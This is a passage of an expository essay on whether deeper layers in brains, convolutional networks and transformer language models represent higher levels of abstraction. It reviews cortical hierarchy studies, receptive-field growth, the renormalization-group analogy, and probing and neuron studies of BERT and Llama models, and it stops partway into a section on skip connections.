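In the 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle and position, while complex cells responded to the same edge across a range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that simple cells get their input from the lateral geniculate nucleus and that complex cells get theirs from simple cells.

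Felleman and Van Essen (1991), in *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, looked for an order of this kind across the whole visual system of the macaque monkey. They compiled anatomists' reports on 32 areas of cortex and counted 305 of the 992 possible connections. Most were paired with a connection running the other way, so the existence of a connection didn't show which of the two areas came first.

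Felleman and Van Essen ranked the areas mainly by where the connections between them ended. The cortex in each area has six stacked layers of cells. If a connection ended mainly in layer 4, they counted it as ascending. If it avoided layer 4, they counted it as descending, and if it ended evenly across all the layers, they put the two areas at the same level. This gave ten levels of cortex, or fourteen with the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus at the bottom and the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus at the top. About 10 percent of the pathways and relationships didn't fit cleanly.

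These are levels of processing, not levels of organization. Felleman and Van Essen count any scheme with "well-defined levels of processing" as a hierarchy, even if information flows both ways, skips levels or runs along parallel routes. They compare such a hierarchy to rank in governments and committees.

The order is also less definite than their diagram suggests. Hilgetag, O'Neill and Young (1996), in *Indeterminate organization of the visual system*, searched for the orderings that break the fewest anatomical rules. According to Reid, Krumnack and colleagues, in *Optimization of cortical hierarchies with continuous scales and ranges*, the search found at least 150,000 equally good orderings, and only limited computing power kept it from finding more. Each breaks six rules, while the 1991 ordering breaks eight. V1 and V2, which are close to the input, stay at the bottom in all of the best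 orderings, but many of the higher areas vary widely in position.

Reid and colleagues got steadier results by placing the areas on a continuous scale instead of on whole-numbered levels. In all ten versions of their analysis, V1 ranked lowest and the same temporal lobe area ranked highest. The visual cortex therefore seems to have a general direction, but its anatomy does not establish a definite number of levels.

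Hilgetag and Goulas (2020) point out in *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks* that many people also misread the diagram, assuming that an area's height is its number of connections from the eye. Ordering the areas by that number gives a much flatter arrangement, which is a much better predictor than the 1991 scheme of how soon each area responds to an image. Hilgetag and Goulas distinguish at least four meanings of "hierarchy" in research on brain networks. One is a sequence of connections, and another is containment, in which smaller units lie inside larger ones, as ion channels lie inside neurons.

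The order in which areas are connected doesn't determine what each one represents. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* describes a ranking based on what areas represent, in which V4 is higher than V1 because V4 represents categories of colour, while V1 represents only wavelength. *Evolving Concepts of Hierarchy* notes that this kind of ranking implies increasing abstraction, while a ranking by how central an area is in the pattern of connections does not. The two kinds of ranking may still agree. *Hierarchical and nonhierarchical features of the mouse visual cortical network* found that, in mice, the size of a cell's receptive field, the region of the visual field to which it responds, generally fits the anatomical order.

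### Receptive fields in convolutional networks

In 1979, the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima modeled an artificial network, the Neocognitron, on simple and complex cells. Cameron Buckner, who tells this history in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), considers it perhaps the first truly deep network. Its descendants, convolutional networks, alternate the same two kinds of operation, convolution and pooling. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter gives a high value wherever its pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears. A pooling layer then shrinks the resulting map, often by keeping only the highest value in each two-by-two block. The next convolutional layer works on the smaller map.

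In this design, a unit's receptive field has to grow with depth. With filters three pixels wide, a unit in the first layer sees 3 pixels across. A unit in the second layer sees three neighbouring units of the first, whose fields overlap, so it sees 5 pixels, and a unit in the third layer sees 7. In general, the width $r$ after layer $l$ is

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter and $j_{l-1}$ is the distance, in pixels of the original image, between neighbouring units in the layer below. Without pooling, this distance stays at 1 and each layer adds 2 pixels. Each round of two-by-two pooling doubles the distance, so later filters add much more.

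| Convolutional layer | Pixels across, without pooling | Pixels across, with 2×2 pooling between layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 38 |
| 7 | 15 | 318 |

To see the full width of a 224-pixel image, a unit needs 112 layers without pooling, but only 7 with it.

Depth therefore tracks spatial scale in a convolutional network. A unit in the first layer can't detect a face 50 pixels wide, because its input is only 3 pixels wide. So the progression from edges to faces is partly a result of the design, and we would expect some version of it whatever the network learned.

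The receptive field is only an upper limit, though, and units depend more on its centre than on its edges. In three layers without pooling, the central pixel can reach a unit by seven paths along one dimension, and each outermost pixel by only one.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed a way to see what units in the middle of a convolutional network respond to. They show the network an image, choose one activation and set all the others in that layer to zero. A second network, the deconvnet, then approximately reverses the operations back to the pixels. Pooling is hard to reverse because it discards the position of the highest value, so they record these positions during the forward pass and use them in the reverse pass.

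*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) summarizes the pictures that such methods produce. Early layers respond to oriented bars and edges, and later layers progress from simple textures to more complex objects. The same review warns that running a filter backwards is not guaranteed to undo it. The recorded positions also come from the displayed image, so some of the detail in a picture may reflect that image rather than what the unit has learned.

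### Edges, parts and objects

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gave the best-known statement of the hierarchical reading. In their account, the first layer of an image network typically detects edges, and the second detects motifs, which are particular arrangements of edges. The third may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of these parts.

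The things in an image form a compositional hierarchy, since a wheel is part of a car. In the network, the unit that detects cars receives output from the unit that detects wheels and from many others, but it isn't made of them. It would still be the same unit if a researcher switched the wheel detector off. Detecting parts before wholes is a good way to recognize cars, but it doesn't make the earlier layers parts of the later ones.

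The word "composing" makes this easy to miss. LeCun and colleagues describe deep learning as "composing simple but non-linear modules". Here, as in mathematics, composing two functions means feeding the output of one into the other. Doubling a number and then adding three is a composition of two functions, but the doubling is not a part of the adding.

LeCun and colleagues have another reason to call later layers higher. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, may share very few pixel values if the dog's pose differs, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose and setting may look almost identical pixel by pixel. To tell the two animals apart, a network has to become more sensitive to the differences that matter and less sensitive to pose and background. They say each module does a little of both.

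Buckner builds his account of "transformational abstraction" on this idea. He starts with John Locke's puzzle that the general idea of a triangle must be "neither equilateral, equicrural, nor scalenon; but all and none of these at once." Berkeley ridiculed this, since nobody can picture such a triangle. Buckner suggests that the general idea is a region in a space of possible representations rather than a picture. In the raw input, the regions for different categories are tangled together, which the neuroscientist James DiCarlo and his colleagues compare to sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. A deep network gradually flattens and separates the sheets. Its filters detect a feature in various positions and angles, and pooling passes on the strongest response, so the next layer can ignore which version of the feature produced it.

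Buckner calls one representation more abstract than another if it better tolerates "nuisance variation", the variation a system must overcome in a given set of classification tasks. Typical examples are differences in position, size and rotation. This definition gives a clear, testable sense in which later layers can be more abstract.

Ordering layers by how much variation they tolerate differs from ordering levels of organization, because it depends on the task. A representation that ignores the angle of a photograph is good for naming a piece of furniture but useless for helping a robot grip a chair. An organism, by contrast, consists of cells whatever anyone wants to classify. Buckner sets aside abstraction by composition, in which a system builds lines from contrasts and triangles from lines, because he thinks older networks with only three layers could do this just as well. He considers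 tolerance of variation the distinctive feature of deep convolutional networks.

### The comparison with coarse-graining in physics

The renormalization group is a precise method physicists use to move from a detailed description to a coarser one. The Ising model, for example, is a grid of tiny magnets, called spins, which each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A physicist can divide the grid into two-by-two blocks, replace each block with a single spin, and work out how the new spins influence one another. Repeating this turns 1,600 spins into 400, then 100, then 25. Each step removes small-scale detail and leaves a description of the same material at a larger scale.

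Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, related this procedure to networks that consist of restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has a layer of visible units $v$ and a layer of hidden units $h$. It assigns every combination of the two an energy $E(v,h)$, and combinations with lower energy are more probable. In the version of the renormalization group that Mehta and Schwab use, which comes from the physicist Leo Kadanoff, a function $T(v,h)$ connects the original spins $v$ to the coarser spins $h$. If $H(v)$ is the energy of the original spins, the energy $H'(h)$ of the coarser spins satisfies

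$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{T(v,h) - H(v)}$$

Mehta and Schwab set $T(v,h) = H(v) - E(v,h)$. The $H(v)$ terms then cancel, leaving the sum of $e^{-E(v,h)}$ over $v$ on the right-hand side. This sum gives the relative probability of the hidden units in the Boltzmann machine, so the coarser spins and the hidden units follow the same distribution.

They also trained a network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from the Ising model. They did not program the network to divide the grid into blocks, but its hidden units came to depend mainly on local patches of spins. This is probably the best evidence that depth can amount to coarse-graining in the physicist's sense.

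The equation holds for any energy function, including that of an untrained machine, so it doesn't guarantee that the hidden units keep the large-scale features and drop the small ones.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) raise a related objection in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* A physicist who uses the renormalization group has already decided to keep the large-scale properties. But a Boltzmann machine learns from unlabelled data, and the data alone don't determine which features are worth keeping. Lin and colleagues therefore think the renormalization group has more in common with supervised learning, in which someone specifies what the network should predict.

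An earlier version of their paper also offered a counterexample to the mapping. Schwab and Mehta replied in 2016 that the counterexample rested on a misunderstanding of Kadanoff's procedure and was compatible with their result. Even if they are right, the mapping covers restricted Boltzmann machines, not the networks researchers now use for images or text.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick explain the success of depth differently. They argue that much of the data networks learn from is produced by a series of simple steps. For example, a few cosmological parameters shape the density variations in the early universe, these shape the microwave radiation that reaches us, and a telescope adds noise. A deep network can undo these steps one at a time. If they are right, the order of the layers reflects an order of causes in the world, and the layers need not match any series of parts and wholes.

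### Simple features in late layers

On a strict hierarchical view, a network's early layers represent simple features, and later layers combine these into complex features that replace them. Guest and Love (2019) tested this view in *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*. They use "layers" and "levels of representation" interchangeably, so they were not trying to challenge the comparison between depth and level. They studied Inception-v3, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. At each layer, they measured how similar images were by correlating the activations those images produced.

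One experiment tested a model for the shape bias, the tendency of children to group objects by shape more than by colour. The model had to decide whether an object was more like one of the same shape or one of the same colour. It favoured shape, as children do, when it used activations from later layers, and colour when it used earlier layers. This result fits the hierarchical view well.

With a more controlled set of images, though, Guest and Love found that later layers represented even simple features, such as orientation and spatial frequency (roughly, how fine a pattern of stripes is), better than early layers did. Shape became relatively more important with depth, but it did not replace the simple features. They describe the result as an inverted pyramid, with more kinds of features at later layers than at earlier ones.

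This result comes from a single network, and another measure of how well a layer represents a feature might give a different result. But it has some independent support. Buckner cites Hong and colleagues (2016), who found that the deepest layers of such networks contained the most accessible information about an object's nuisance properties, which the layers are supposed to tolerate. He suggests that this is because any property of an object is easier to represent after the object itself has been represented. An early layer may respond to hundreds of edges in a photograph of a room, but the tilt of a chair is hard to find among them until the network has grouped the edges that belong to the chair.

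If a late layer represents both orientation and object category, we can't assign the layer a level based on its content. We can at most rank its features, which fall at several ranks.

A difficult task does not necessarily depend on late-layer features. Guest and Love modelled pigeons that had learned to classify medical images as accurately as expert human technicians, and found that the birds may have relied on very low-level visual information.

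### Why the geometry doesn't carry over to transformers

In a standard transformer, depth has no built-in connection with scale. There is no pooling between layers, so a prompt of 500 tokens has 500 vectors after every layer, all with the same number of dimensions. Attention also removes the limit on the receptive field. In a GPT-like model, the 500th token can draw on all 500 tokens in the first layer, so later layers cannot extend its receptive field.

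Some transformers restrict attention in many of their layers to a window of recent tokens. Across those layers, the range of tokens that can influence a position grows with depth, much as it does in a convolutional network. If each layer attends to the previous 1,000 tokens, two such layers can carry information from 2,000 tokens back.

Even when attention has unlimited range, it has little to collect in the first layer, because the vectors at other positions contain little more than the identity and position of their own tokens. Later layers can use what earlier layers have computed at each position, so more complex features can appear with depth. Each added layer gives the computation another step without increasing the amount of text a token can reach.

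Vision transformers can be compared directly with convolutional networks because they do the same job. They cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The original base model, from 2020, divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches and adds one extra token for classification. It keeps the same 197 vectors, of 768 numbers each, through all 12 layers. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the grid shrinks across the main stages from 56 by 56 positions with 256 numbers each to 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each.

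In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared early vision transformers and convolutional networks by measuring how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images. Early and late layers differed clearly in the convolutional networks, while the vision transformers' representations were much more uniform from the first layers to the last. In the transformers' early layers, some attention heads attended to nearby patches and others attended across the whole image. In the late layers, nearly all of them attended to distant patches.

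When Raghu and colleagues trained the transformers on a much smaller set of images, the early layers did not develop local heads, and the models performed worse. Starting with local detail seems useful for recognizing images, but a transformer has to learn to do this from data, whereas a convolutional network does it by design.

The Swin Transformer, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, brought back the convolutional geometry. It restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, so the grid shrinks with depth again. Li and colleagues then showed in *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection* (2022) that a transformer whose grid stays the same size throughout could compete with such designs at detecting objects in images. Their detector needs maps at several scales because objects come in different sizes, but it makes all of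 them from the last layer's output, so the scales don't correspond to different depths.

A progression of features can still appear without the shrinking grid. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues visualized what units in vision transformers respond to, and found simple patterns and textures in early layers and whole objects in late ones, much as in convolutional networks. They describe this as going from "abstract patterns" to "concrete objects", whereas LeCun and colleagues call the later layers the more abstract ones. Both descriptions are reasonable, because "abstract" can mean not depicting anything in particular, as with a pattern of stripes, or covering things that look very different, as with the category "dog".

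## How abstraction changes with depth in language models

A transformer's later layers could represent more abstract content than its earlier layers, even though the later layers are not made up of the earlier ones. Researchers can test this by comparing what different layers represent. The answer depends on what they mean by "abstract", and studies of language models use the word in at least four ways.

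| Meaning of "more abstract" | A less abstract feature | A more abstract feature |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging to a later stage of linguistic analysis | "Run" is a verb here | "She" refers to the doctor |
| Depending less on exact wording | The text ends in the word "substitutes" | The text is about television |
| Relating more things to one another | An apple is edible | A seed is to a tree as an egg is to a chicken |
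| Being further from the tokens that the model reads or produces | The next word ends in "-ing" | "Bank" means the side of a river |

These meanings can conflict. Linguists usually identify nouns at an early stage of analysis, so being a noun is not very abstract in the first sense. But thousands of words with little else in common are nouns, so being a noun may be more abstract in the second sense than being about television.

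### The language-processing pipeline in BERT

Older language software often worked in stages. It labelled each word's part of speech, then worked out the grammar of the sentence, then who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow this order. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only the vectors for the words it had to label, so it could use information from the rest of the sentence only if BERT had encoded that information in those vectors.

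They located each task in two ways. For *mixing weights*, they gave the probe a weighted average of all the layers and let it learn the weights. If $s^{(l)}$ is the weight on layer $l$, and the weights sum to one, the "centre of gravity" is

$$\sum_l l\, s^{(l)}$$

A high value means that the probe relied mainly on late layers. For *cumulative scoring*, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. If adding layer $l$ improves the score by $\Delta^{(l)}$, the "expected layer" is

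$$\frac{\sum_l l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_l \Delta^{(l)}}$$

Suppose layer 2 adds six points to the score, layer 10 adds two, and the other layers add nothing. The expected layer is then (2 × 6 + 10 × 2) / 8 = 4.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, information about parts of speech appeared earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. The order was much the same in the 12-layer version. Syntactic tasks tended to depend on a few layers, while the information for semantic tasks was spread across nearly all of them.

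The order also holds only on average, and individual sentences often break it. Tenney and colleagues give the example of a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs". In the early layers, the probes labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to "organization", meaning the team, only after the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as the one that was beaten. In this sentence, information from a later stage of the pipeline seems to have corrected the result of an earlier one.

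Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, doubted that the data show a pipeline. They re-examined a 2019 study by Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues, who had reported surface information in BERT's early layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. That study used two surface tasks (such as predicting the length of a sentence), three syntactic tasks and five semantic ones. Niu and colleagues found the layer where each task's probe did best and compared these layers with the supposed order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.596 for all ten tasks, but 0.269 without the surface tasks. On these figures, surface information comes early, but there is little sign that syntax comes before semantics.

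The second figure, though, depends heavily on how one labels the tasks. Three of the five "semantic" tasks are to identify the tense of a verb, the number of the subject and the number of the object. A reviewer pointed out that these are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues agreed in a footnote but kept the original labels. If we count the three tasks as syntactic, the same calculation gives about 0.60 instead of 0.269. Performance then peaks at layers 6 to 9 for the six syntactic tasks, and at layers 9 and 12 for the two remaining semantic tasks. Two tasks are too few to establish an order, but the low correlation is weaker evidence against the pipeline than it first appears.

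Niu and colleagues also raise objections that don't depend on these labels. The differences between layers can be tiny. On the tense task, layers 6 and 11 differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Of the two measures that Tenney and colleagues used, the expected layer correlates very strongly with the pipeline order (0.933), but the centre of gravity correlates only weakly (0.319). The expected layer is also not very informative for a task that improves gradually throughout the network. If all 24 layers contributed equally, it would be 12.5, although nothing special would happen there. Niu and colleagues think the results fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

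They also built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights for layers and for positions in the sentence, and trained it with 20 different random seeds. Kendall's tau was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The layer that received the most weight varied from sentence to sentence and from seed to seed, but the position was much steadier. For example, when the task was to tell whether the subject was singular or plural, the probe concentrated on the subject noun in almost every layer. For most tasks, the relevant word was a better guide than the layer to where BERT holds the information.

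Other models in BERT's family may also arrange the same information differently. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* that ELECTRA, unlike XLNet, tends to encode linguistic knowledge in its deeper layers. They attribute such differences to the models' training objectives and architecture. If they are right, a feature's depth depends partly on how the model was built and trained, not only on how abstract the feature is.

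### What a probe's accuracy shows

Most of this evidence comes from probes, which may have learned the task themselves. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 used for parts of speech, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A language model can't have learned these made-up labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

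Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that is not a transformer:

| Probe | Layer of ELMo | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The neural network and the linear probe did equally well on the real task, but the neural network could memorize almost any labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The comparison between layers is a bigger problem for claims about depth, because layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy but layer 2 has clearly higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may have the higher accuracy because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

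*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a way to tell whether a representation encodes a property, but the measure has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74.5 percent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity, the gap between those scores, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone, because a vector that clearly identifies a word also makes that word's random label easier to learn.

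Chance in training can affect probe results as much as the choice of measure. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 on parts of speech with one random seed, 97.48 to 97.31, but layer 2 scored higher with another, 97.48 to 97.38. A different measure, based on how briefly the labels can be written down given the vectors, ranked the layers consistently. The problem persists with newer models. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes for syntax with three seeds each. Across seeds, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 48 to 63 percent for Gemma-4 E4B, but only from 98 to 100 percent for Qwen3-14B.

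*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied a harder test, comparing BERT with copies whose weights had been replaced by random numbers. At every layer of the trained model, probes for positive or negative sentiment did far better than guessing, but not reliably better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech reliably beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives even random layers. But if the information was already in the embeddings, a probe's success at layer 10 doesn't show that the first ten layers computed it.

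A probe can pass all these checks even if the model doesn't use the property, as Tenney and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as activation patching.

### Shallow and semantic patterns in MLP layers

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, avoided some of these problems by studying individual MLP neurons without training a probe. Each neuron has two vectors. Its *key* determines which inputs activate it, and its *value* is what it adds to the residual stream when it is active. Ignoring a constant term, an MLP with input $x$, keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ therefore produces

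$$\sum_i \text{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and labeled each one as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9. One neuron in layer 1, for example, responded to texts that ended in "substitutes", regardless of topic. Layers 10 to 16 had more semantic patterns, and a neuron in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows. Some neurons combined the two, such as one in layer 6 that responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases".

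Only one student judged each neuron, but a second test didn't rely on anyone's judgement. Geva and colleagues removed the last word from the texts that most strongly activated 1,600 neurons. Activation fell less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, as we would expect if upper neurons depend less on exact wording. This is good evidence that abstraction in the second sense increases with depth, at least in this model. But the evidence covers only the texts that activate a neuron most, and a neuron may respond to quite different things when it is weakly active.

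### Word identity and grammar in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) has since repeated some of this work on 25 models, including larger ones, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, in six languages. It compared how easily a probe can read a word's lemma (its dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as the past tense, which "walked" and "jumped" share).

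Linear probes identified a word's lemma most accurately in the first few layers, where they were right 80 to 100 percent of the time, and less accurately in deeper layers. Among the English results, accuracy fell most in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from about 90 to 30 percent. By contrast, accuracy for inflection stayed between 90 and 100 percent in nearly all layers and models, though it was somewhat lower for Turkish.

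Li and Subramani interpret these results as extending the hierarchical view to newer models. The decline in lemma information fits that view well, since later layers seem to move away from the individual word. But information about inflection remains, and it should decline too if deeper layers replaced grammar with meaning. Orientation and other simple features similarly remained in the late layers of the image network that Guest and Love studied.

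Information can also remain when probe accuracy declines. Small neural networks recovered the lemma from late layers considerably better than linear probes did, so part of the change is in how the model stores the word. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also implies that, in the decoder-only models it covers, the complete state after any layer still identifies every word of the prompt.

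### Two peaks in a 70-billion-parameter model

Layers can also be compared by relational complexity, an idea from psychology. A relation between two things is more complex than a property of one, and an analogy between two relations is more complex still. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) trained probes for all three on Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers).

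Bogdan gave the models short texts such as "An apple" and trained probes to predict properties such as whether the object was edible. For relations, he used pairs such as "church" and "organ" and asked whether people had rated them as related. For analogies, he used sentences such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". Some of the false analogies were hard to detect. In "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg", both pairs are related, and only comparing them reveals that the second is in the wrong order.

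In the smaller model, the probes did best on properties at layers 2 to 7, on relations at layers 8 to 12 and on analogies at layers 10 to 15. This is probably the clearest case of a rise in abstraction in a recent language model. But the order may also reflect what the model has to compute first, whether or not we call the later results more abstract. The model can hardly relate a church to an organ before it has represented both, or compare two relations before it has worked out each one.

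Another of Bogdan's experiments distinguishes between the two explanations. He added about 100 words of unrelated filler after the original text and trained the probes on the vector at the last word of the filler. The probes could still detect whether the first two objects were related, but they now performed best at deeper layers. The filler does not make the relation between a church and an organ any more abstract. A plausible reason for the shift is that the model first represents the relation near the two words, and attention heads in later layers then carry it forward. Bogdan suggests that deep layers may compress earlier text "potentially without meaningful abstraction".

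In the 70-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy on relations and analogies peaked twice, first around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33, then declined in the second half of the network. Both peaks appeared in all four experiments on these tasks and were clearest in the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. If this accuracy indicates how abstract a layer is, abstraction rises, falls and rises again before declining in the later layers.

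Bogdan offers two possible explanations and calls both speculative. The network may contain two hierarchies, one for short stretches of text and another for the whole context. Or the model may use information about the whole context to revise what it computed at the first peak. In the experiments with filler, information about the earlier words increased just where the dip occurs in the short texts, which fits either explanation. The dip between the peaks is in how well a probe can read a relation, and it doesn't show that the model becomes less abstract there.

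The later layers have another pattern that is hard to fit into a hierarchy. Between about layers 40 and 70, relations were easier to read from the attention sublayer's output in one layer, harder in the next and then easier again. The same layers tended to be easier or harder to read across different experiments. If we ranked these layers by how clearly their attention outputs represent relations, many neighbouring layers would be far apart in the ranking.

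### Why the middle layers are often the most abstract

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes four stages, based on a study of five families of decoder-only models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The evidence comes from removing layers or swapping their order, and from attention patterns, probes and individual neurons.

In the first stage, *detokenization*, the model assembles tokens into words and names. A long word such as "refurbishments" may enter the model as several tokens, none of which has the word's meaning. In Pythia 2.8B, an attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of such words to the last one. Attention also favours nearby tokens more in early layers than in later ones.

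The second stage is *feature engineering*, in which the model builds features that depend on context. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in another about a robbery. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined.

They used the *logit lens* to check whether the model already had a definite next-token prediction at that point. This method applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after a given layer, as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers, the resulting probabilities were still spread over many tokens, so the distinction between the two meanings of "bank" was readable well before the model had a definite prediction. This fits the finding in *Correctness Is a Direction* that good and bad answers are easiest to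 separate well before the last layer.

The geometry of the activations also changes in the middle layers. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarizes work by Emily Cheng and colleagues, who estimated how many dimensions the activations of five large models use. At each layer, the vectors had 4,096 entries but lay close to a curved surface with only tens of dimensions. The estimated number of dimensions peaked in the middle layers, where probes became worse at reading surface features of the text and better at reading syntax and meaning. The peak didn't appear in untrained models or on random text, so it seems to reflect something the models learned about language.

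Li and Subramani found a different pattern when they counted how many directions account for most of the variation among the vectors. This number generally fell with depth, and in some models one or two directions were enough in the middle layers. A few directions with very large values can dominate such a count, so the two results may be compatible. But treating either number as a direct measure of abstraction would be unsafe.

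### The return to tokens in the last layers

Lad and colleagues distinguish two more stages after the middle of the network. In *prediction ensembling*, many neurons combine to turn the model's features into a prediction of the next token. In *residual sharpening*, the model removes features that no longer help and makes its prediction more definite. They add that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that different tokens may follow different paths.

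The turn towards tokens follows from how the model produces its output. After the last layer and a final normalization, the score of a token $t$ is

$$z_t = u_t \cdot x$$

where $x$ is the final vector and $u_t$ is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Nothing comes after this step except the softmax. If the model is to choose "Italy" over "Italian", the difference has to be present in $x$ in a form that this one multiplication can pick up. It is not enough for $x$ to represent the right country.

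The prompts "Rome is the capital of" and "The capital of Italy is" concern the same fact. A middle layer could represent that fact similarly for both, but the last layer has to favour "Italy" for the first and "Rome" for the second. "Rome is in" and "Milan is in" concern different cities but need the same answer. Training therefore pushes the last layers to group texts by what comes next, which may not match grouping them by meaning.

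The neurons show this change. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a *prediction neuron* if it strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens, and a *suppression neuron* if it strongly lowers them. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85 percent of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues used the activations of 32 such neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", which is a much more concrete property than what a passage is about. Probes on some single suppression neurons did about as well as the model's own predictions.

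Geva and colleagues found a similar change when they checked whether the token that each neuron's value promoted most was the next token in the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance. For one layer-15 neuron, "part" was the next word in 92 percent of the 50 texts that activated it most, as in "owing in large part". Geva and colleagues caution that early layers may represent tokens differently from the output, in which case this method would underestimate their match rate.

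The keys in these same upper layers respond more to topics than to exact words. A late neuron can thus respond to something fairly abstract and have a very concrete effect, so even a single neuron need not have one degree of abstraction.

Bogdan's results include a smaller sign of the return. In the 3-billion-parameter model, properties such as being edible became harder to read after the early layers and then slightly easier again in the last ones. He suggests that the model becomes less abstract there in order to predict the next word. Tenney and colleagues also noticed that adding BERT's last one or two layers sometimes lowered a probe's score.

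However, the last layers can change a prediction's meaning as well as its wording. Geva and colleagues looked at 100 cases in which the final MLP changed the model's leading prediction. In 66 of them, the new word was semantically distant from the old one, as when "people" became "same". In the other 34, it was related, as when "later" became "earlier".

If we rank layers by their distance from tokens, the middle layers rank highest and the last layers fall back towards the level of the first. Buckner defines abstraction by tolerance of nuisance variation, which may give a different ranking. A late feature that favours "Italy" does not depend on which Italian city the prompt named, so by that standard the last layer could be the most abstract.

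## What skip connections do to the order of layers

A probe at layer 20 reads one vector per token. Because of the skip connections, that vector is a running total to which every earlier sublayer has added something, so it has parts in a fairly literal sense. The states passed between layers might form a hierarchy of parts and wholes, even though the layers themselves are not parts of one another.

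### The state after a layer as a sum

Take a single token position. Let $e$ be its embedding, and let $a_l$ and $m_l$ be the attention output and the MLP output of layer $l$. After layer 1 the state is $e + a_1 + m_1$. Layer 2 adds $a_2 + m_2$, and so on, so the state after layer $L$ is

$$h^{(L)} = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. After layer 20, the sum has 41 terms: the embedding, 20 attention outputs and 20 MLP outputs.

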